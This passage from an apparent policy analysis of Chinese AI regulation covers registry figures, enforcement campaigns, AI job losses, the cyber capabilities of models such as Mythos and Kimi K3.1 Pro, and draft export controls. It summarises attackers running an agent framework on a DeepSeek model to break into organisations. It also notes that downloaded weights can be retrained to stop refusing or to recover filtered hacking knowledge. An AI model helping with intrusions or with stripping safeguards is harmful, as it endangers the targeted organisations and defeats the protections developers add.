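The CAC regularly publishes the number of services that have completed the procedure. Between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 748 did so, 446 of them in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total rose much further in 2026, according to two reports by the business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the CAC's November notice.

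| Up to | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The pace rose from about 30 completed filings a month between January and April to between 60 and 67 a month from May onwards.

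These figures count only approvals. The CAC does not publish how many applications it refused, how many companies gave up or how long the others waited. The 133 services it cleared in September and October 2026 would be nearly all the applicants if 140 had applied, but only a third if 400 had. The figures also leave out companies that never applied because they expected trouble, and changes that officials demanded before approving a service.

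This seriously limits the figures' use in forecasting. They do show that the CAC does not use filing to keep most generative AI away from the public, since it has cleared more than 1,200 services. They do not show how it treats the most capable models, because a frontier chatbot and a small customer-service tool each count as one service.

### Enforcement after launch

Once services are running, the CAC relies heavily on campaigns, periods of concentrated inspection that last a few months. In spring 2026, following its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it announced a four-month campaign against what it called "chaos" in AI applications. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the list of harms had grown to include data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material for models to learn from, and security threats from AI agents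 and digital humans, computer-generated figures that can pass for real people. CNCERT had issued its warning about the OpenClaw agent less than two months earlier, which may be why agents were on the list, though the timing alone does not prove it.

Regulators have also acted against deception by requiring providers to label AI-generated content so that viewers do not mistake it for real. These requirements, together with new rules for particular sectors, led to stricter enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). China Daily reported that an official at the China Internet Network Information Center told reporters in September that Chinese authorities had drawn up about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. Several of the measures he described promote AI in particular sectors, so the figure does not count only restrictions.

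The rules on human-like services have probably done the most to change what large developers offer. They are meant to limit emotional dependence, especially among children, on chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a character. The rules were still a draft in December 2025 and took effect on 15 July 2026. As that date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable human-like custom agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The CAC cleared one human-like service through the ordinary filing procedure in September or October, so the rules did not end such products altogether.

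In all these cases, the authorities acted against a product or a feature. A company that withdraws a companion chatbot can still use the same model to write code or answer questions.

For a flagship model with tens of millions of users, filing is close to certain and a serious restriction on political grounds seems unlikely, because the CAC can usually get what it wants through milder measures. If a chatbot starts giving unacceptable answers about a Party leader, the developer can block the topic within hours and retrain the model later, and it has a strong incentive to do so before anyone orders it to. Withdrawal would become more likely if the developer could not fix the fault, or if the answers had already helped people organise a protest. The CAC would then be dealing with a threat to public order, and it would have the power to act alone.

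Open weights weaken this control. A developer can tune its own chatbot to pass the test, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The filing rules apply again if that person offers the altered model to the Chinese public, but the CAC has little power over someone who runs it privately or abroad. So far the agency has mostly policed the services ordinary people in China use to reach a model, and these services matter most to its purpose.

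### Jobs as a newer concern

The State Council wants AI to spread through the economy quickly. Its August 2025 document *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called the AI+ opinions, sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It already called for stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

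Officials paid more attention to AI's effect on jobs in 2026. On 27 January the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security said it was drafting a document on the subject (Li 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). State media were reassuring at first. In a comment on the Huanqiu news site, Qiu Chaoyi argued that earlier technologies had also destroyed some jobs and created many others, and that people need not treat AI as a monster. In June the State Council published an employment plan for 2026 to 2030 whose "bottom line" is avoiding mass unemployment. The plan requires the state to track how AI creates and destroys jobs (The Next Web, *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs*). It also gives priority to stable employment in labour-intensive industries (Huang, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related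 jobs*).

The State Council's General Office signed the promised document on 16 October and published it a week later, according to United Daily News's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. It sets 18 tasks in six areas, from training to social insurance. Three of its provisions could slow the use of AI.

One measure is a job-risk assessment for AI projects that could have a large effect on employment, in fields where companies already need official permission to enter the market (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). Another directs authorities to be cautious about the scope, strength and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries. The third encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them retrain or change jobs. The General Office also placed AI job losses under the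 state's existing system for preventing mass unemployment, so officials have to prepare contingency plans for them.

The rest of the document is about using AI to create jobs, and parts of it would benefit AI developers. It directs government investment funds to support AI companies on market terms and calls for high-quality open-source communities, according to ITHome. The labour authorities and the development and reform departments are responsible for carrying it out, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*. The CAC, which can remove a chatbot, is not one of the bodies it singles out.

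The public has been less patient. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a dispute in autumn 2026 over Lao Gan Ma, a popular chilli sauce brand. Social media users threatened a boycott after reading that an AI inspection system had let the company cut its manual quality-control staff from 600 to 48. The posts attributed the figures to a company executive, but Lao Gan Ma has denied the allegations. The story spread anyway, which suggests many people were ready to believe it.

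### Would unemployment lead to real limits on AI?

Job losses from AI could plausibly lead the Chinese government to intervene. The Party cares deeply about social stability, and mass unemployment is one of the things most likely to disturb it. United Daily News reports that the jobless rate among people aged 16 to 24, not counting students, was 18 per cent in September 2026. Any government would worry about unemployed young people who could blame AI for their situation. Public anger has also changed the rules before, as it did for delivery riders in the 2021 rules on algorithms.

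That precedent also shows the limits of the argument. The CAC changed how companies could use the algorithms on workers but left them free to keep building them. The October document likewise deals with the adoption of AI in workplaces. It says companies may "explore" the buffer period, so an employer that skips it breaks no rule. The risk assessment is the firmest of the three provisions because it comes before an official approval, but it covers only projects with large effects in some fields. Colville adds that Chinese companies have often found ways around laws meant to protect jobs.

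The government is not yet under much pressure from unemployment either. The urban rate was 5.2 per cent in September 2026, the same as the 2025 average. Youth unemployment was 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier, a small change that could have many causes, and even a larger rise would be hard to attribute confidently to AI. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University, who reviewed the research in August 2026, found that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether companies actually adopt it, which tasks it replaces, what skills workers have and the surrounding institutions. They called for better measurement of actual adoption. There is no known unemployment rate at which the government would move from its current plans to restrictions, and officials who wanted to act on a threshold would first have to agree on what to measure.

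Most of the remedies for AI-related job losses under discussion in China would not restrict AI itself. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, recommends a better welfare system and changes to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's home district. This approach suits the government because it lets officials help people who lose their jobs without giving up the promise to put AI applications almost everywhere by 2030.

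A sharp rise in layoffs could still overcome this preference, particularly if it hit one industry or city at once and people blamed AI. Officials would then probably look for a use of AI that already needs a permit. Driverless taxis are an obvious candidate, since a city could slow approvals without a new law and many drivers would benefit. Restricting a frontier model would protect drivers much less directly, because their jobs depend on what taxi companies are allowed to put on the road, and a ban on training the next model would leave existing systems in place.

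## Cyberattack and weapons capabilities

Officials can restrict a companion chatbot or a driverless taxi without changing the underlying model. A model's ability to break into computers is harder to separate from the model, because it comes largely from general skill at reading and writing code. The same skill is valuable for defence, since the search for a flaw in a bank's software is much the same whether the aim is to repair it or to break in.

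The Chinese state therefore has reason to want such models and to limit who else has them. A government that gets one first can repair its systems before attackers find the flaws. It loses that head start once the model spreads, and attackers then have the advantage wherever repairs are slow. Chinese officials first faced this problem in 2026 with an American model, before any Chinese developer had a comparable one.

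### The alarm over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of major flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other programs, and that some of this ability had emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. The company kept the model from the public but gave a group of large companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first. The group included Apple, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese companies.

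Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese organizations would stay exposed to the software flaws Mythos had found for longer than Glasswing members would, according to comments translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the same software. Glasswing members would be told about the flaws and could fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. The analysts may have overstated the delay for open-source software, since its fixes are normally public. But Chinese users would still have to install those fixes, and they would not learn about any flaws that Glasswing members kept to themselves.

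In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, a related model for general use. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July Mythos was still available only to trusted US organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of the article's unnamed sources told Reuters, which supplied the report, that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

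Bloomberg's sources gave a similar account a month later. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, they said Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied it to China even for ordinary use. Officials were preparing countermeasures, including possible sanctions on US AI companies, in case Washington acted first. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, they had no immediate plan to use them.

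The alarm was probably real, since two news agencies reported it separately and it matches what state media and Chinese security companies were saying publicly. But officials had a motive to air the grievance in August, because Xi was due to visit the United States in September.

### Building an equivalent and guarding what exists

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, is the best-known advocate of a Chinese equivalent to Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou argues that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war because they deter one another, and that China needs the same kind of deterrent in cyberspace. The comparison is shaky because a country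 can usually tell who fired a missile at it but may not know who broke into its networks, and because a cyber weapon can stop working as soon as the other side repairs the flaw it relies on.

Zhou's other argument is stronger. If Americans can use such a model to search Chinese systems for flaws and the Chinese have nothing similar, the Americans will know more about those systems than their owners do, which he calls "one-way transparency".

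On 24 June, 360 presented a tool called Tulongfeng as China's version of Mythos. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic capability. To compensate, his company combined existing models with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. It said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify either figure, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou's views carry some weight because he sits on China's top political advisory body, but he also sells security products to the government and profits from its worries about security.

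In the same weeks, MOFCOM led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. NDRC officials attended. One source told Reuters that officials had discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law. In October, MOFCOM proposed a ban on exporting certain AI attack tools.

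Zhou wants China to have more of this capability, and MOFCOM wants to limit how much of it leaves the country. The state can pursue both aims by keeping a powerful model within China, but not if the developer publishes its weights, because foreign governments and criminals could then use the model too.

In July 2026 the staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to estimate what Beijing would do with such a model. In *China's Mythos Moment* they considered an ordinary release, a staged release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, and indefinite secrecy. Three contributors put the chance of a staged release at 65, 45 and 45 per cent, and of an ordinary release at 20, 45 and 35 per cent. A fourth thought secrecy was most likely, at 45 per cent.

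These are informal guesses. As evidence for an ordinary release, one contributor pointed out that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come out without visible scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities. Another expected tighter control because open release brings China only diffuse benefits, such as a better reputation abroad, while the harm falls on a security establishment that does not want hacking tools to spread.

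### What Chinese models can do

Officials had domestic evidence of the problem before Mythos appeared. In November 2025 CAICT, the research institute under the MIIT, published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT looked at, among other things, how often people without expertise obtained complete attack code. This is sensible to measure because beginners have more to gain from a model's help than experts do.

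Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes what is probably the same study and reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The two accounts are compatible if CAICT placed most of the other thirteen models in a middle category. There is no public sign that any agency later restricted the two high-risk models. A poor result from a state-affiliated tester was apparently not enough to prompt state intervention, at least in 2025.

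Chinese models have become much better at these tasks since then. Moonshot's internal benchmark tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company announced in October 2026, scored 81 per cent, up from 33 for its predecessor, according to Colville. On one important cybersecurity benchmark, it came within 3 percentage points of Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. Moonshot's figures lack independent confirmation, but the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on its own cybersecurity tests. It noted that the model did not refuse any questions on safety grounds.

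Attackers are already using Chinese models. In autumn 2026 the US security company CrowdStrike reported on a campaign by the China-linked hacking group VAPOR PANDA. From 17 October the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and US defence and semiconductor organisations. CrowdStrike saw the group attack targets in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a program that gives an AI model tools to carry out parts of an intrusion, and ran it mainly on a DeepSeek model.

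iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports several details that make the finding less dramatic. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got in and continued their work at nine organisations, far fewer than the 200 they targeted. A human operator directed the campaign throughout. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic too. DeepSeek's model was clearly good enough for real attacks, but the group could probably have managed without it.

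The campaign was also less alarming for Beijing than an attack on a Chinese bank would have been, because the targets CrowdStrike described were abroad and the attackers were apparently Chinese. The campaign began the day after MOFCOM proposed the ban on 16 October, so it cannot have prompted the proposal. But officials may already have known about ARTEX, which Google's investigators had been finding in other attacks since late August, including some by criminals seeking ransoms.

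### What developers changed

Between August and November 2026, four large Chinese developers took steps to make their models less useful to attackers or harder for attackers to obtain (Ding and Anderson).

| Developer and model | What it did | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Carried out security reviews and told organisations about flaws in their systems before release | Yes, since August |
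| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks | Yes, since 5 November |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Removed material on attack methods and kept defensive material | Yes, since early November |
| Alibaba, newest flagship Qwen | Reduced offensive abilities and withheld the full model's weights | No |

Moonshot published the most useful measurement. A similar version of K3.1 Pro without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent on the internal benchmark, 9.5 points more than the released model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks, but the precautions cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Moonshot attributes this to better coding data, which had improved the model's cyber abilities along with its general ones. Colville concludes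 that filtering slows the growth of these abilities but will not stop it while models keep getting better at code.

Filtering has another weakness when the weights are public, because a skilled user can train some of the missing knowledge back in. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

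Alibaba's decision to keep the weights gives it more control, because it can watch for suspicious requests, block users and change the safeguards later, and officials can order it to do so. Z.ai's approach leaves the model's abilities intact and gives some defenders time to prepare. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was also exploring limits on some capabilities.

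### Orders, expected rules or the companies' own judgement

Ding and Anderson link these changes to the export ban that MOFCOM proposed in October. The dates support this only in part. Z.ai had finished its review by August, and Z.ai and Concordia AI had proposed filtering in a September report. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after MOFCOM's proposal, far too soon to have filtered the training data for a model with roughly three trillion parameters, trained the model and compared it with an unfiltered version.

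However, the companies could have been expecting rules since the summer. Alibaba and Z.ai attended MOFCOM's meetings, and Reuters reported on them in July, so the other developers also had about three months' notice that their best models might face limits. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights has good reason to make its model look less like a weapon before officials decide what to restrict.

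Private orders are harder to rule out. Chinese developers are in regular informal contact with regulators, according to ChinaTalk, and would probably seek approval before releasing a very capable model. But the four companies acted quite differently, which suggests that no agency gave them all the same instructions. K3.1 Pro also refused nothing in Artificial Analysis's tests, which would be odd if an official had told Moonshot to make it safe.

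The companies themselves say they are worried about harm. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real damage. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is loose because it allows Moonshot to publish anything slightly weaker than the world's best model, and it rises whenever an American company makes progress. A security agency would probably want a fixed ceiling.

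Commercial interest also helps explain this, especially for Alibaba, which can charge for access to a model that nobody else can run. Overall, the companies' own judgement and the rules they expected seem to explain more than direct orders do, but this is an inference from dates and public statements.

Comparing what a company offers at home and abroad would provide better evidence. Export rules cover only what leaves China, so a company mainly responding to them could keep an unfiltered version for domestic customers. A company worried about harm would filter both versions. If officials wanted the capability for themselves, state agencies might get the full version, and outsiders would probably not hear about it. If MOFCOM drops the entries on attack tools from its final list and developers keep filtering, the expected rules cannot have been their main reason.

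The release of K3.1 Pro is the closest thing so far to a test of ChinaTalk's question. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November and did so on 5 November, when developers already had to register such exports. If officials examined the model's cyber abilities, they did so quickly and out of public view. They did not publicly block K3.1 Pro, which had some filtering and was near the level of Mythos 5, though a close result on one benchmark does not make the two models equal.

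### Biological and chemical weapons

According to Exame's *China alerta* (2025), Chinese technical bodies warned in the September 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework that, without adequate controls, extremist and terrorist groups could learn to design, make and use biological and chemical weapons, which would make existing control systems ineffective. The CAC guided the drafting, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains.

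The warning has had little effect on the documents that developers must follow or have strong reason to follow. The filing standard has no category for weapons. AI Safety in China notes that TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. The guidelines do include AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents that companies should prepare for.

The most specific Chinese text is the voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. One of its red lines is that a model must not make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The framework recommends testing for this with two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Companies that signed the updated industry commitments in July 2025 also promised to assess misuse "in frontier fields", a phrase broad enough to include biology without naming it.

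Chinese developers have published little about their models' cyberattack and weapons capabilities. Moonshot has released cyber scores, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyber offence and self-replication but kept the results private. Comparable results on biology or chemistry from the large Chinese companies are much harder to find. Tencent acknowledged both cyber and biological risks when it released Hy4, but the data filtering it described covered only hacking, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). This narrow filtering is weak evidence that expected rules influenced Tencent, since the proposed export ban deals with cyberattacks and gives developers no reason to remove biological material.

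The main reason for the difference is probably that Mythos and the ARTEX attacks gave officials concrete events to respond to, while there is no comparable public case of someone using a Chinese model to make a biological or chemical weapon.

The risk from biological weapons is also harder to measure than the risk from cyberattacks. A cyber test can run entirely on computers, and the model either breaks into the target or fails. WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench test what a model knows, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of danger, and a regulator would find it hard to choose a score at which to intervene. Rivalry with the United States also matters less for biological weapons, because a model that helps amateurs make pathogens would threaten both countries, whereas Chinese officials can easily imagine Washington using Mythos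 against their networks.

If convincing evidence appeared, Beijing might act against this danger more readily than it has against cyberattacks. Officials want Chinese companies to have models that find software flaws, but they gain nothing when the public can get instructions for a weapon. Developers could also remove the most dangerous biological material without making their models much worse at writing code or answering customers. Removing it would mainly hurt medical and chemical research, where the same knowledge has legitimate uses. Officials could limit that harm by letting approved laboratories use the full model through an API and allowing public weights only for a filtered version.

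## Loss of technology to foreign rivals

Most of the technologies that MOFCOM proposed to control in October 2026 are in fields where Chinese companies lead or are catching up, such as solar cells, gene therapy, chip design and large AI models. Attack tools make up only a small part of the list. In the other fields, officials worry mainly that a foreign company will buy, license or copy the technology. The state has already acted on this worry, and the two best-known cases in AI both began with the prospective sale of a Chinese product to Americans.

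### From TikTok to Manus

MOFCOM and MOST issued their export catalogue in 2001, revised it in 2008, and didn't change it again until 2020, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's US assets went to an American company. Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue, as The Straits Times reports.

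TikTok owes much of its value to the algorithm that picks each user's videos, so the change gave Beijing a say in any sale without the ministries having to forbid the deal or name the app. The order of events suggests that they had TikTok in mind, although MOFCOM describes changes to the catalogue as routine. Revisions have since become more frequent, with others in 2023 and 2025 and a new draft in 2026.

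The Chinese state undid Meta's deal for Manus after the parties had signed it. Meta had offered $2 billion, according to UDN's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*. A Beijing team launched the Manus agent in March 2025, then moved the company's headquarters to Singapore but kept affiliated companies in China. The fullest account of the official reasoning is in Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an online digest that looks machine-compiled and deserves some caution. It reports that the NDRC gave three grounds: the team had developed the core technology in China, the product processed huge amounts of user data, and the Singapore headquarters had not completed its legal separation from the Chinese affiliates.

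According to the same digest, the NDRC cited both the export catalogue and the rules on reviewing foreign investment. The catalogue had no entry specifically for AI agents at the time, so the investment rules were probably the main legal basis. The October draft would add such an entry.

### The July consultations

In July 2026, three news organisations reported that officials were discussing wider controls with AI companies. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Sing Tao Headline's *中国据报拟收紧AI模型管控 忧技术被用于网络战及生物武器* (2026), officials were considering a stricter review of models before launch. If reviewers found sensitive technology, they could delay the release or bar certain classes of users, including foreign companies, from using the model. Officials feared that rivals would use Chinese technology against China. They also objected, on commercial grounds, that Western laboratories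 had adopted a Chinese technique for using computing power more efficiently.

Reuters cited three sources in its report on MOFCOM's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, the sources said that the limits on overseas access might apply only to future models and that officials had not decided whether or when to introduce them. Officials were also considering limits on who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

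According to UDN, two people involved in the discussions told the Financial Times that foreign customers would no longer be able to download some models' weights but could still use the models through the cloud. MOFCOM was also asking about limits on moving key training data abroad, on foreign takeovers of companies that make AI agents, and on foreign manufacture of advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Some companies objected that the stricter measures could slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive.

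All three reports rely on unnamed sources. The October draft confirms much of their content, though it is milder than some of the ideas from July.

| Idea reported in July | Announcement No. 48 |
|---|---|
| Stop foreigners downloading the best models' weights | Licence needed, but automatic for open release |
| Keep cloud access for foreign customers | API access left outside the controls |
| Curb foreign takeovers | Registration when ownership or control passes abroad |
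| Keep key training data in China | Controls on models trained on core or important data |
| Limit foreign manufacture of Chinese chip designs | Licence for some designs, automatic for manufacture abroad |
| Review models more strictly before release | Not included |
| Limit who may fund AI start-ups | Not included |

The companies' objections may explain why the draft treats open weights and chips more softly. MOFCOM says it listened to major companies before publishing it. Reviews before launch and limits on investors may still be under consideration, because an export catalogue would be an odd place for either. The reviews would fit better with the CAC's filing procedure, and the investor limits would fit better with the NDRC's security reviews.

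### The October draft

Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of them and would need a licence to export the other 26. Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The table condenses Akin's list, the fullest in English.

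| Field | Export prohibited | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core data and offered as a service | Models trained on important data and offered as a service; core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decision-making above set levels |
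| Cyberattack and defence | Generating malicious code and altering it to escape detection, above set levels | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Media, speech and language | Certain systems for verifying AI-made media, used to manage risks from cross-border data | Highly accurate detectors of AI-made media; hiding information in images or video; voice recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
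| Hardware | None | Some AI chip and memory designs; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors |

The controls cover the technology but not goods made with it. A company could export a device containing a listed chip design, for example, but would need a licence to hand over the design.

MOFCOM says most AI technology would remain free to export. That is probably true of the many small models and applications that Chinese companies produce, but the draft would cover several of the most advanced models.

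### The tests for large models

For those models, the draft covers what it calls core technology. This includes the weights, source code, architecture (the design of the network) and key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), as well as methods for training more efficiently and running the finished model faster. Publishing the weights does not reveal most of this, so the draft would protect secrets even for developers of open models.

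The core technology of a model needs a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 calculations, known as floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world on certain measures at the time of export.

The draft's wording suggests that exceeding any of the three thresholds is enough for a model to be controlled. ChinaTalk, which quotes the Chinese text, and both law firms read it this way. Important data belongs to a separate entry. The Associated Press report in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* also treats size and ranking as alternatives and does not tie them to the data. The Straits Times, however, describes controls on models that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking, which would exempt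 a huge model trained on ordinary data.

The tests differ greatly in how many models they cover. On 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that, according to figures ChinaTalk cites from the research group Epoch AI. The same threshold appears in a 2023 US executive order and a California law, which is consistent with MOFCOM's statement that it drew on international practice.

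The parameter test already covers at least five models. ChinaTalk lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The fifth, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, was announced later in October and has roughly three trillion parameters.

The gap between the two tests comes from a design called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computing power, which is scarce in China. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, but the "A95B" in its name indicates that only about 95 billion are active at a time.

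Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, by a common rule of thumb. The Qwen model would therefore need about 175 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^26 operations. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion would be enough. A rule based only on operations would miss many large Chinese models.

Whether a model is covered also depends on which parameters officials count. ChinaTalk counts total parameters, as do press reports that name Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max as covered. This is the natural reading, since a model's advertised size is normally its total. But if only active parameters counted, a model with 95 billion of them would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 20. Adding the word "total" to the final text would settle this.

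The ranking test is the least predictable. According to ChinaTalk, it relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad and by large industrial platforms, but does not specify which ones. The possible measures include overall performance, skill at particular tasks, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the list is open-ended. Evaluators use different tests and often disagree. A cheap model of modest ability could need a licence because it is widely used around the world, and making a model safer could also bring it under the controls.

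Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a model could also need a licence in March but not in June, if newer models had overtaken it by then. This suits a policy of guarding only the latest technology, but a company negotiating a sale could not be sure whether it needed a licence until the day it delivered the model. The test does make the parameter threshold harder to evade, because a strong model kept to 1.9 trillion parameters would probably still appear in the top ten of at least one ranking.

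### Training data and agents

The entries on training data apply to models of any size. A model can fall under the controls if it was trained on core data, the most sensitive class under Chinese data law, or important data, the next most sensitive, even if the data never leaves China. The CAC defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. For instance, a company that trained a model on sensitive industrial records could need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer.

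Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain two exceptions for important data. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data the developer used and three conditions hold: the important data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in its field, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers.

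If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data and still qualify. That is a lot of data, so the three conditions may matter more than the percentage. The exceptions do not exempt a model that needs a licence because of its size or ranking.

The entries on agents set performance thresholds for accuracy, success rate, the length of the tasks an agent can complete and its ability to operate other software. An ordinary customer-service agent might well fall below them. The outright ban covers high-performance agents for settings such as defence and critical infrastructure.

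The cyber entries are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The draft bans the export of technology for generating malicious code if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A model sold for writing software might be capable enough to fall under the ban, even though nobody designed it as a weapon. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat a system's intended use as an important factor, along with its measured ability and actual functions. Most coding models would escape the ban if MOFCOM looked mainly at intended use, but a test based on ability alone could block a powerful model that had easily passed the other export controls.

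### What already binds companies

The new prohibitions and licences were apparently still proposals in early December 2026. The comment period ended on 15 November, and two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) confirmed that the consultation was over. On 1 December, the Korean law firm Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also treated the changes as a proposal. Law firms sometimes publish such notes well after writing them, so these two do not completely rule out a very recent adoption.

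The duty to register exports of the listed technologies with MOFCOM, by contrast, has been in force since 16 October. It has four triggers:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- authorising its use abroad, for example by licensing a model's weights;
- passing ownership or actual control of technology in China to a foreign party;
- any other case that MOFCOM specifies.

Registration also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. A company that had delivered half of a model's technical files under an earlier contract would have to register before sending the rest.

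ChinaTalk notes that the change-of-control trigger closely follows the Manus case. Under the final catalogue, a similar deal could need an export licence as well as an investment review, and moving the headquarters to Singapore would not remove the technology from Chinese jurisdiction. It is less clear how much foreign investment amounts to a change of control, and National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions.

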